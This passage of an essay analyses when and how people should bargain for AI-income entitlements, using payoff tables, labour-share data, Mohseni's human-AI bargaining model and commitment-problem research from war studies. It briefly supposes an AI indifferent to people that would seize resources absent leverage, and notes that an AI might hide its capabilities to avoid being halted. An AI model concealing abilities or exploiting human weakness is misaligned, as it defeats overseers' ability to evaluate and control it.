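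Nobody knows how much future decision-makers will care, but research on retirement accounts suggests that a simple arrangement can cope with this uncertainty. *Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asks how a government should divide compulsory savings among accounts with different penalties for early withdrawal. If every household is equally tempted to withdraw early, one account with a penalty of 1 − *β* (20% if *β* is 0.8) is close to the best possible system. If households differ, the government can come close to the best with two accounts, one with no penalty and one that nobody can touch before retirement. A guaranteed minimum with full discretion above it has the same structure. The parallel is loose, because a pension system covers many households at once, while people bargaining over AI may face a single successor whose *β* they can only guess.

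The saver also knows what form her savings will take, whereas people would have to choose a minimum worth roughly the same whichever economy arrives. Shares in AI companies would be a poor choice because they could be worth little in economy B. A claim on general tax revenue would be safer.

Finally, the saver can impose a rule on herself without giving anything up in exchange, and the theorem assumes that the rule will hold. People must bargain for their rule and will probably have to concede something to get it.

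### A third choice in the two-period example

Suppose people can sign a minimum that is worth 50 in either economy and costs them 5 in concessions. If the bargaining window shuts, they keep the minimum and end up with 45. If it stays open and they learn which design is right, they replace the minimum with that design and end up with 95. With learning certain, the minimum is worth

45*h* + 95(1 − *h*) = 95 − 50*h*.

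Waiting is worth 100 − 90*h* and signing a full design now is worth 70, as before.

| Closing chance (*h*) | Wait | Sign the minimum | Sign a full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.5 | 92.5 | 70 |
| 0.125 | 88.75 | 88.75 | 70 |
| 0.33 | 70 | 78.3 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 55 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.60 | 46 | 65 | 70 |

Waiting is best when *h* is below 0.125, the minimum is best between 0.125 and 0.5, and a full design is best above 0.5. The minimum helps most when *h* is 1/3, where waiting and a full design are tied and the minimum beats both by more than 8.

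Learning is rarely certain, though. If the window stays open and people have learned nothing, they can still replace the minimum by guessing at a full design, which is worth 70 on average, or 65 after the concessions. The minimum is then worth

45*h* + (1 − *h*)(65 + 30*q*).

| Chance of learning the right design (*q*) | Closing chances at which the minimum is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 to 0.50 |
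| 0.5 | 0.125 to 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.125 to 0.14 |
| 0.2 | None |

The lower limit never moves, because people who hold a minimum can use new information just as well as people who have signed nothing. The upper limit falls quickly as *q* falls. If *q* is below about 0.29, the minimum is never the best choice, and people should either wait or sign a full design. The minimum is therefore a sensible compromise only if people have a reasonable chance of learning something worth waiting for.

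If learning is certain, a guaranteed minimum can be the best choice only if what people give up for it is less than a third of what it adds to the fallback. This minimum adds 40, so people should give up no more than about 13 for it. A minimum worth only 20 would add 10, so giving up even 5 would be too much.

AI companies might not ask for much in return for agreeing to a small minimum. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a 3% tax on the revenue from using AI models and called it a "reasonable solution to the problem", although it was against his economic interest. A company may readily accept a tax like this because it is small, but a tax that small might raise far less than a worthwhile minimum would cost.

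### Caps, voiding rules and review dates

Forethought suggests several ways to stop an early agreement from settling too much. The simplest is a cap. For example, a society could forbid anyone to stake more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, so that someone who made a terrible bargain would still have at least 90%. A country could likewise promise only a small part of its future tax revenue or land in exchange for a guaranteed minimum.

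Voiding rules would let people escape agreements that were foolish when they made them. Courts can already release someone from a contract because of duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but poor judgement is not usually enough. Forethought thinks the parties could go further, for instance by letting a chosen future AI model cancel the deal if it finds the terms were badly conceived. The model would have to distinguish real mistakes from bad luck, and the parties would have to trust it. A stronger side could also use such a rule to get out of paying, so people would be wise to exempt the guaranteed minimum from it.

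A narrower exception might still be worthwhile, because keeping to the floor could do serious harm in an emergency. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a well-informed but biased decision-maker whose information an auditor can check at a cost. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The decision-maker can act freely within the limit or, when the limit would do real harm, request an audit and do what the facts justify. For an entitlement, that could mean an independent body confirming the emergency before anyone cuts the payments. If audits cost more, this rule may no longer be the best one. An escape clause would also be dangerous if the stronger side appointed the auditors.

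Under staged renegotiation, an agreement covers only a limited period. Forethought gives the example of a deal that divides resources likely to be useful within twenty years and commits the parties to negotiate the rest near the end of that time. The signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which Forethought cites, provided for a review after thirty years partly because they did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be to them.

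Forethought also acknowledges that a party that has become more powerful by the review date will get better terms, and that if both sides know the agreement is about to expire, they may race to strengthen their positions until the original deal collapses. The guaranteed minimum should therefore have no review date. If it expires along with everything else, people will have nothing to fall back on just when they need to bargain.

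### Committing to part of a position

The rest of the settlement need not stay completely open either, because people can commit to how they will bargain before they commit to terms. DiGiovanni analysed this possibility for AI systems that bargain with each other in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in June 2026. In the model, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Each eventually commits to a "program", a procedure that determines what the agent will demand and what it will do if they can't agree. Bargaining begins once both know the other's program.

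Before then, each agent can commit to some constraints, try to find out what the other has committed to, or prepare in ways such as thinking more or developing better ways to prove its commitments. DiGiovanni expects an agent might want to make partial commitments early and choose a single program later. For example, it could promise never to accept less than half, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular theory of rational choice. An AI developer could also write strong norms of impartiality into a public specification of how its model should behave.

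A guaranteed minimum is a partial commitment about the outcome, but people could also make partial commitments about procedure. A legislature might require a referendum before anyone gives up a permanent public claim on AI income, or appoint a body to propose terms for the next round. It could do either without knowing which design is right. MacAskill's example of the American Constitutional Convention follows the same logic.

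Partial commitments can also make bargaining fail. If Alice has promised to accept no less than 50% and Bob then insists on 70%, they can't agree, and each does whatever they had planned for that case, which may mean conflict. DiGiovanni's agents can reduce this danger by making their commitments conditional on each other's. Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob will give in, but otherwise accept half. In the model, all commitments are fully credible and the agents have no private information. But voters can replace a real legislature, so people would find it much harder than Alice to make such a conditional promise convincing.

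### When a minimum gets in the way

People who want a full entitlement may worry that a guaranteed minimum will become the most that anyone gets. Once it exists, politicians can treat the problem as solved and AI companies can say that they have already paid. A cash payment might also crowd out other kinds of claim, such as ownership. Even Michael Tubbs, a former mayor of Stockton, California, who works with Mayors for Guaranteed Income, does not think income is enough. The New Republic quotes him as saying, "People who are going to be harmed have to have an ownership stake."

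Winning a guaranteed minimum first may also weaken support for the remaining entitlements. Campaigners may stop after a partial victory, voters who feel protected may lose interest, and those who feel cheated may stop trusting the campaign.

In the two-period example, both worries amount to a chance that people end up with only the minimum when they could have had the right design. If learning is certain and *h* is 0.2, the minimum is worth 85 and waiting is worth 82, so a fairly small side effect is enough to reverse the choice. People should wait if signing the minimum raises the chance of getting nothing further from 20% to more than 26%. The case for the minimum is most robust when *h* is 1/3, where that chance can rise to 50% before another choice becomes better. Advocates of a minimum need an answer to this objection because they can't count on a large margin.

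A minimum that grows automatically would help, since people would not have to win a new campaign for each increase. The House bill's tax rates rise with unemployment, and Bores's payments start when AI displaces enough workers. Legislators could also define the minimum as a share of all non-labour income. In Tabarrok's fastest-growth case, non-labour income would grow about fivefold in ten years, and so would the minimum. A fixed sum would be worth the same or less, and the people who depended on it would have to ask for more.

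The choice of concessions matters for the same reason. If people approve every data centre the companies want in return for a minimum, they will have much less to offer or withhold next time. That loss would be far larger than the 5 in the example. They would do better to offer a few permits, or a tax promise that expires, and keep the rest of their leverage for later rounds.

Even so, people may have less bargaining power when they negotiate the rest. Suppose *h* is 0.2 and learning is certain, but people who negotiate later can get only half of what the right design would add to what they already have. Waiting is then worth 46, the minimum 65 and a full design signed now 70. Losing bargaining power hurts people who wait much more than people who hold a minimum, because the minimum keeps half of the full value out of the later negotiation. People with a minimum can also turn down any later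 offer worth less than 50, provided the stronger side can't threaten to take the minimum away.

But the full design is best in this case, even though people have to guess. When *h* is 0.2, the minimum is better than a full design only if people can still get at least 62.5% of the additional gain in the second round. Someone who expects people's bargaining power to decline quickly therefore has good reason to prefer a minimum to waiting, and may have even better reason to ask for everything now.

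## How fast human leverage is falling and how fast useful knowledge arrives

People who agree on every payoff in the two-period example can still disagree about whether to wait, because their estimates differ for *h*, the chance that the bargaining window shuts, and *q*, the chance that they learn which design is right. Nobody can observe either number, but evidence from 2026 gives some idea of which way people's leverage is moving and how much they have learned so far.

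### What leverage consists of

The obvious way to judge how much leverage people have left is to look at how capable AI has become. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a reason not to rely on this. The paper models a bargain over a fixed stock of resources between humanity and an AI that does not care about people at all. Three quantities matter:

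- *n* is the share of its output that the AI would lose if people stopped supplying what it needs from them, such as labour, chips and power.
- *m* is the further share it would lose because of the costs people could impose on it if bargaining failed.
- *w* is the share of the resources that people need in order to be as well off as they were before AI.

Let κ be what the AI could produce with all the resources and people's full cooperation. If it leaves people *w*, it produces κ(1 − *w*). If there is no deal, it keeps everything but produces only κ(1 − *n* − *m*). In this slightly simplified version of Mohseni's first result, the AI prefers the deal only if

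*w* < *n* + *m*.

An AI's capability, κ, cancels out because an AI that is ten times as capable loses ten times as much without people's help and also gives up ten times as much by leaving them any resources. The outcome depends instead on how much the AI still needs people and how badly they could hurt it.

Capability matters indirectly, because *m* is a share of the AI's output. If people can block 10 units of production, *m* is 10% for an AI that produces 100 units and 1% for one that produces 1,000. Mohseni also assumes that a more capable AI will need people less, so *n* falls too. This assumption is plausible, but Mohseni accepts that dependence may not end if new tasks for people keep appearing.

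People may not need much leverage to stay as well off as before. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth of them, so *n* + *m* has to be just over 20%. If AI makes resources twenty times as productive, 5% is enough. Optimists have this in mind when they say that growth will make it possible to support people with a small share of resources. But an AI that neither needs nor fears people has no reason to leave them even 5%, unless it cares about them. People would also need more leverage to get a real share in the gains, since *w* only restores what they had before.

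Mohseni adds that an AI's dependence gives leverage only to suppliers whom nobody can undercut. If several identical groups can each provide an input, they compete until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A million electricians who bargain separately may have almost no leverage over a company that needs a thousand of them, while a union or a government that controls the supply may have a lot.

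The model also applies if AI remains a tool. The other party is then whoever controls the AI, and how people fare depends on how much that party needs, fears or cares about them. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring both what AI systems can do and how much of what they use still requires people. Official statistics do not measure this reliance on people directly, so the evidence below consists of proxies.

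### Economic leverage

Workers' share of income is the most widely quoted indicator, and it is falling. The table shows this share for American nonfarm businesses.

| Quarter | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The 1960 figure comes from Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and the 2000 figure from Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*. The latest figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947, and comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. On a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third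 quarter* (2026). If the share for the full year is also below half, it will be the only year since 1929 in which that has happened.

AI can explain only part of this. On Phillips's chart, the labour share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall came well before current AI. Economists also disagree about how much of the fall reflects weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record their income, as International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) notes.

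The speed of the decline depends on the period measured. From early 2000 to mid-2026, the labour share fell by an average of about 0.7% of its value a year. If people's gain from an agreement shrank at that rate, they could wait more than fifty years before losing a third of it, the limit in the two-period example. At the rate of the drop between the first and second quarters of 2026, they would reach that limit in about six years. A single quarter is weak evidence of a trend, but it is enough to make the fifty-year figure look too optimistic.

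The labour share is also a poor measure of *n*, because it reflects what workers receive rather than how much production would fall without them. Technicians might account for 2% of a data centre's costs and still be able to shut it down. Workers with a large share of income may have little leverage if they are easy to replace.

Job losses are a more direct sign that companies need fewer people, and so far there have been few. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, as saying in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers. Barr also saw signs that in some sectors AI was substituting for workers, especially younger and less experienced ones.

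Employers blamed AI for 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced in the first ten months of 2026, according to *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026). That is more than twice the 54,836 for all of 2025, but less than 0.1% of American jobs. The October figure was only 1,265, the lowest of the year. Companies may also prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, cites Anthropic data showing that the occupations most exposed to AI include computer programming, customer service and data entry. Exposed jobs won't necessarily disappear. The essay also cites the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, who point out that jobs made up of many different tasks are harder to automate completely. Unemployment among recent graduates rose above the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so the gap isn't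 clear evidence of an effect of AI.

The share of all tasks that AI now performs is harder to establish. According to 方, roughly 17% to 20% of American firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. A firm can count as a user without automating anything, so these figures are weak evidence of how many tasks people have stopped doing.

Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes two strikes in which organised workers could still use their economic leverage. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting after striking for nearly five months. American dockworkers later failed to get a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries but secured protections against fully automated equipment. Both groups were hard to replace quickly, which fits Mohseni's point about undercutting. The strikes don't show that workers in general could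 do the same.

Governments also still depend on workers for revenue. Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in the United Kingdom. If either percentage began to fall quickly because AI companies were paying the difference, that would be a better warning of falling human leverage than most measures of AI capability.

This evidence suggests that economic leverage is falling slowly. Workers are getting a smaller share of what businesses earn, but most companies and governments would still be in serious trouble without them.

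### Political leverage

In spring 2026, voters did not seem very interested in AI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that it had not reached Americans' top twenty issues, and that no more than 1% named it as the country's most important problem in an April Fox News poll. State legislators had proposed many AI bills, but those about work mostly dealt with monitoring employees or using software to hire and fire them. According to the essay, no state or federal bill yet addressed the mass displacement of workers.

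That description was out of date within weeks, when Sanders introduced his bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies. In November, Reuters reported that a backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure had helped swing the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, wrote more cautiously in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

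Public attention is rising, but legislation on entitlements has hardly moved, and none of the bills that would give people a lasting claim had become law by early December. People's political leverage looks roughly flat, though they have become more willing to use it on AI issues. They can still vote out the party in power, as they could before 2026.

The essay predicts that a real populist backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. The threshold is admittedly arbitrary. It rests on estimates that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. Those estimates come mostly from recessions, when output falls too. Nobody knows how voters would respond if they lost their jobs during a boom. But the effect could spread well beyond those who lose their jobs, because people also judge the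 economy by what happens to their neighbours, friends and children.

If this is right, political leverage could rise while economic leverage falls. People might be best placed to bargain some years from now, when displacement is obvious but companies and governments still depend on them. This is a strong argument for waiting, and it fits the history in the essay. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and populist movements, and the British welfare state followed wartime mobilisation and mass union organisation. Workers and voters won these settlements after they had been hurt.

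But the peak might be short, and people might not recognise it until afterwards. The essay warns that if displacement arrives before anyone has prepared good policies, politicians will turn to bad ones. Political adjustment to the Industrial Revolution, which the essay describes as the closest precedent, took most of a century, and factory owners still needed workers throughout.

### Forecasts of when AI could do most work

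Current indicators may mislead if automation is about to speed up, and experts disagree widely about whether it is. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of around 5%. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that they forecast 6% in both 2030 and 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly.

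The same economists were much less sure how many adults would still be in the labour force. In the rapid scenario, their forecasts for 2050 ran from roughly 45% to 65% of adults. The share is now a little above 60%, so the forecasts range from hardly any change to the loss of about a quarter of the workforce.

An earlier survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), polled 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The dates they gave depended heavily on the question.

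| What AI would be able to do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Outperform people at every task without help | 2027 | 2047 |
| Fully automate every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An AI that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, so a gap of 69 years between the two medians is hard to defend. The survey is also three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. If the window closed when the forecast milestone arrived, and the risk were the same every year, a median of 2047 would imply about a 3% chance of closing each year, and a median of 2116 less than 1%. If people were certain to learn the right design eventually, they could wait about twelve years in the first case and more than fifty in the second.

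Leverage could also disappear before full automation. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose work Dorrell summarises, find that wages can keep rising if automation is slow enough. But if automation outpaces the build-up of machines and other capital that people work with, wages can collapse while some tasks still need people. This makes a forecast of when AI will be able to do everything less useful for estimating *h*.

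### What delay costs even if the window stays open

People who delay may lose the power to act. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) studies another problem with waiting. If wealth becomes more concentrated in the meantime, the same policy may achieve less.

The computer model simulates 2,000 households over 600 periods, as the share of tasks done by machines rises from about half to about 95%. Some households persistently earn higher returns on their wealth than others, so wealth gradually concentrates. The government can tax that wealth, but owners hide part of it and move some abroad as the rate rises. Wossnig tracks every payment and holding so that no money appears from nowhere.

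In the main version of the model, a wealth tax has a very large effect on inequality. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 if every household has the same wealth and approaches 1 if one household owns everything.

| Policy | Gini coefficient of wealth at the end |
|---|---|
| No government | about 0.63 |
| Income tax and basic income | about 0.58 |
| 1% wealth tax | about 0.19 |
| 2% wealth tax | about 0.15 |
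| 5% wealth tax | about 0.17 |

Wossnig also simulates the same wealth tax with later and later start dates. The later the tax starts, the more inequality remains at the end of the simulation, and each further delay adds more than the last. Wossnig concludes that concentrated wealth is hard to disperse and that governments have a shrinking period in which they can do it easily. Wossnig reports this result without numbers, so it shows the direction of the effect but gives no yearly figure to use in the two-period example.

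The growing harm from delay is weaker evidence than it appears that waiting makes inequality harder to reverse, because a tax that starts later also has less time to work before the simulation ends. Suppose a tax removes 10% of the remaining excess inequality in every period. If it starts 30 periods before the end, 4% of the excess will be left. If it starts 20 periods before the end, 12% will be left, and if it starts 10 periods before, 35% will be left. Each further delay of 10 periods causes a larger increase in the final excess, even though the tax works equally well whenever it begins. To test whether waiting itself makes inequality harder to reverse, a simulation would have to run each tax for the same number of periods.

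Other features make the numbers unreliable as forecasts. In the model, the government takes shares from wealthy households at their accounting value, and a large transfer does not depress share prices, so Wossnig treats the reductions in inequality as upper limits. Two of the charts on timing, foreign ownership and the speed of concentration come from earlier runs of the research programme, whose first model had a wealth tax with no avoidance. The path of automation is also an input.

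Two omissions from the simulation matter as much as its results for the timing of entitlements. First, the government can impose its tax at any date, however rich and powerful the owners have become, so the loss of leverage would add to any harm from delay that Wossnig finds. Second, the government introduces the same tax whenever it acts, so the simulation leaves out the main reason for waiting, which is to use the extra time to find a better tax.

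### What people have learned about design

Since 2024, policymakers have learned more about which designs to avoid. Several American politicians have proposed charging AI companies for each token their models produce. Wossnig cites Dave Friedman's objections that companies decide what counts as a token and that the price of a token has fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year. A fixed charge would soon be either prohibitive or negligible. The House bill described earlier partly avoids this by taxing the value of tokens rather than their number.

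It has also become clearer that the best design depends on where the AI companies are. In Wossnig's model, a country like the United States can tax their profits through ordinary taxes on its own wealthy residents, but a country like the United Kingdom cannot, because the profits go to a foreign owner as licence fees. The model puts these fees at about 13% of output a year. A 15% tax on income from robots does not apply to the fees and raises 1.5% of output, while a 10% levy on AI revenue raises 3.7%. The exact amounts depend on an assumed profit margin, but a British negotiator already knows that the profits go abroad and has no reason to wait on that point.

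In an American trial whose results were published in 2024, payments of $1,000 a month reduced the share of recipients in the labour force by two to four percentage points, according to Wossnig. This helps in setting a basic income while most people still have jobs, but it is little evidence of how they would live on one if there were no jobs to leave.

Whether a few AI companies will keep the profits is the most important question in the two-period example, and it remains open. Two models from 2026 make nearly opposite predictions about which assets will be valuable.

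*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) starts from the premise that production needs both thinking and physical equipment, and that whichever grows more slowly will earn a rising share of income. People keep a stable share if AI remains a tool, because human thinking is then scarce. If AI can do every essential task, thinking becomes plentiful, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers, robots and other equipment. Growiec and colleagues therefore favor giving people capital, or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital income and rises with it.

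In Wossnig's model, by contrast, competition drives down the return on computers and robots because anyone can build more of them. The lasting profit goes to whoever owns the trained models. An entitlement made up of data centres and robots would do well in Growiec and colleagues' economy and badly in Wossnig's. The results differ mainly because of different assumptions about competition, so better mathematics won't settle the disagreement.

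Barr thinks much depends on the same question. Reuters quotes him as saying that competition could make AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", or a handful of companies could collect most of the gains. The first outcome is roughly economy B in the two-period example, and the second is roughly economy A. He said "no one knows" how widely people would share the benefits.

Some evidence should arrive within a few years. Wossnig notes that the leading AI companies still lose money and do not expect to be consistently profitable until about 2029 or 2030. By then it should be clearer whether they can charge much more than their costs, or whether free models, many of them Chinese, have forced prices down. Countries may also learn how much of automation's effect on workers is unemployment and how much is lower wages. This split is the least certain number in Wossnig's model, and changing it within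 a plausible range moves the model's unemployment rate by more than 20 percentage points.

Other questions will probably stay open until an AI-run economy exists. One is when to switch to taxing capital, as Korinek and Lockwood foresee. While people still consume most of what the economy produces, a tax on computing power discourages useful investment. The tax becomes more appropriate once AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes. In a simple version of the model, the best rate on AI capital is then about 4% a year. Even extensive data from 2030 is unlikely to show whether the economy will reach that point.

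Better knowledge of AI's abilities may not help much. Disagreement among the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey came mainly from uncertainty about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from uncertainty about whether AI would become very capable. Their disagreement could therefore persist until such systems are in wide use.

People can raise *q* without waiting longer by collecting better data. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that AI companies should concentrate on publishing figures about how customers use their products and which workers those products displace, and leave the design of a social contract to those affected. This seems right, but if a high figure would trigger a new tax, the companies would have a reason to report a low one. Mohseni finds a similar problem with tests of AI systems. If people would halt any very capable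 system, even a well-aligned one may have a reason to hide what it can do.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still change its course but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses have organised themselves around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

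For AI entitlements, this would mean that *h* and *q* rise together. The 2026 evidence only partly supports this. Some useful knowledge, such as who keeps the profits from AI, could arrive while companies and governments still need people. The knowledge needed to settle the design for a fully automated economy will probably arrive after they stop needing people.

If people delay until 2030 and have a 40% chance of learning which design is right by then, they should accept up to a one-in-six chance that the opportunity to fix entitlements closes over those four years, or about 4.5% a year. Current indicators suggest that the risk over the next year or two is lower than that, since displacement is small and voters are paying more attention. But the earlier date in the researchers' survey already implies about 3% a year, and anyone who believes Amodei's warning would put it higher. On these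 figures, a short wait is defensible, but waiting until the economy is fully automated is much harder to defend.

Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve the dilemma. He advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and prefer choices they could correct quickly and cheaply. That works well for a pilot scheme or a tax rate, but making an entitlement easy to correct also makes it easy to cancel.

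## Whether an early agreement would be kept once leverage is gone

People who sign early need the agreement to hold after they have lost the leverage that won it. Even a well-meaning government may be tempted to break a promise once keeping it no longer seems best, a problem known as time inconsistency. A side that has grown much stronger also has less to fear from breaking its word. A party whose power is rising therefore cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, which researchers who study war call the *commitment problem*. This can do harm before anyone breaks a promise, because the side losing power can foresee that risk and may act first.

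### Why a rising power can't simply promise

War destroys things that both sides want, so it is puzzling that rational leaders ever choose it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to war. They may fail to find it because each side hides what it knows about its own strength, or they may find it but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

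Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) extends his 2004 work to explain when an inability to commit leads to conflict. In the model, two sides divide a stream of wealth. Neither can bind itself to a future division, but each can take a drastic step that locks in a share and destroys part of the total. The share each can lock in changes over time. If it changes far enough and fast enough, bargaining fails even when both sides know everything about each other.

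For people facing automation, the drastic step might be a general strike that ends in nationalisation. Suppose the economy produces one unit of wealth today and one tomorrow. By acting now, people could lock in 80% of both units at a cost to themselves of 0.2, which leaves them

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4.

The stronger side would be left with 0.4, so it would like to give people enough to make a deal. It can hand over all of today's unit, but it can credibly promise only the share of tomorrow's that people could win with the leverage they still have then, because it will have no reason to give more.

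| | People | Stronger side | Would people accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced settlement | 1.4 | 0.4 | |
| Best offer if people could win 0.3 tomorrow | 1.3 | 0.7 | No |
| Best offer if people could win 0.5 tomorrow | 1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

In the middle row, people force a settlement and 0.2 goes to waste. A binding split of 1.5 and 0.5 would leave both sides better off. The stronger side would sign it today, but people have no reason to believe that side would deliver the second instalment.

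Powell's general condition compares the shift in power with the gain from avoiding a fight. Let *W* be the total wealth, *M*ₚ and *M*ₛ what people and the stronger side can each secure if people act today, and *M*ₛ′ what the stronger side can secure tomorrow. Leaving out discounting, bargaining fails if

*M*ₛ′ − *M*ₛ > *W* − (*M*ₚ + *M*ₛ).

The right side is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. If people could win 0.3 tomorrow, the stronger side could secure 0.7, a rise of 0.3, and the deal would fail. If people could win 0.5, the rise would be only 0.1 and the deal would succeed. The rise equals 0.2 when people can still win 0.4.

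Better forecasts don't help here, because the offer fails when the parties correctly predict that people will be too weak to enforce it. Powell compares the problem to a contract dispute in which both parties would save money by going to an arbitrator instead of a court, but only if the loser can't ignore the arbitrator's decision.

Rapid growth makes the problem worse, because the stronger side can pay in advance only out of what already exists. Suppose tomorrow's output is 5 units and a forced settlement still costs people a tenth of the total. Forcing a settlement is then worth 4.2 units to them, so they could accept an offer only if they would be able to win 64% of tomorrow's output, compared with 40% without growth. The stronger side could hand over shares in future production instead of today's goods, but that works only if people can keep the shares.

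Some concessions themselves shift power. Powell's example is Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis, where territory affected how well each side could later bargain or fight. A region that approves a data centre in return for money may be in a similar position if the data centre runs the systems that replace its workers.

The example assumes that people can act together on a very large scale. If they can't, the stronger side doesn't need to offer even 1.3.

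### What happens in the laboratory

The commitment problem is hard to isolate in real wars because they have so many causes. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, used laboratory games to separate its effect from that of private information. When power was shifting, the commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but private information made no significant difference. Quek also examined Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War and found them consistent with the laboratory results.

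*Preventive Wars*, a University of Nottingham discussion paper (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), reports an experiment on this problem with students in Nanjing. A rising player and a declining player divided 10 tokens in each of two stages. In each stage, the rising player made an offer, and the declining player could accept it or fight. A fight ended the game and cost each player 5 tokens, and the winner took all 20. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

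Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could hand over at most 10 before becoming the stronger player, so a declining player who cared only about average winnings should always have fought in that stage. Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature of the game at a time.

| Version of the game | Early fights in theory | Early fights observed |
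|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 100% | 56.6% |
| Declining player's early chance of winning is 70% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | 0% | 44.3% |
| Players can send each other messages first | 100% | 28.9% |
| Same two players meet in all 20 rounds | 100% | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 0% | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 100% | 71.8% |

As the theory implies, players fought less when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding offer. But binding offers prevented only about a fifth of the fights, while non-binding messages prevented about half. After exchanging messages, some pairs seem to have settled on 5 tokens in each stage, so the declining player had to trust the rising player for half of the payment. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens about two-thirds of the time in the basic game and less than a third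 of the time after exchanging messages.

It is less clear whether the rising players deserved any trust. In the basic game, those who reached the second stage offered an average of 0.47 tokens out of 10. But the average first offer was 8.3, and over half of the rising players gave away all 10 tokens at the start, so keeping everything in the second stage often made the overall split even. Declining players ignored non-binding announcements about the second offer.

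Binding offers raised the declining player's average winnings from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens, while the rising player's barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.6. In theory, the rising player should have ended up with 9. Many rising players offered too little to prevent a fight, and others offered more than they needed to. If AI companies expect to bargain no better than this, they may be less eager to bind themselves than the theory suggests.

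The results show that people don't always strike first when that is the best move in theory, and that talking makes them less likely to do so. But these students earned about $10 each, and the declining player still had a 30% chance of winning a fight in the second stage, so the results are weak evidence of how a government or company would treat a population that could no longer fight back at all.

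Growth looks more helpful in the laboratory than in the arithmetic above. *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which two players shared a sum equally in each of 21 rounds unless one challenged the other. A challenge destroyed part of the sum, and the players divided the rest according to their strength, which shifted steadily from one to the other. Conflict was most common when the sum shrank from round to round and least common when it grew, although in theory the change in the sum should have made no difference. The rising player challenged more often than theory predicts when the sum was shrinking or constant, but not when it was growing. A boom might therefore make the stronger side more willing to leave existing terms alone. But the equal split was the game's default, so neither player had to trust a promise to get it.

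### Giving away power instead of promising money

Powell notes that Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's explanation of democracy has the same structure. They argued in 2000 that nineteenth-century European elites gave the vote to poorer citizens, who were likely to tax them, because the elites sometimes faced a serious threat of revolution. The elites could promise to share their wealth, but everyone knew the sharing might stop once the threat passed. Extending the vote gave poorer citizens control over future taxes, so they could keep the transfers going afterwards.

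A promise of money can be enough if the threat keeps coming back. Acemoglu and Robinson used this argument to explain why Germany, where a well-organised socialist movement kept up the pressure, got a welfare state before full democracy. In the example with one unit a day, suppose people have an even chance of recovering their strength tomorrow and winning 0.8, and otherwise get nothing. Their expected share is 0.4, just enough for them to accept the stronger side's offer today.

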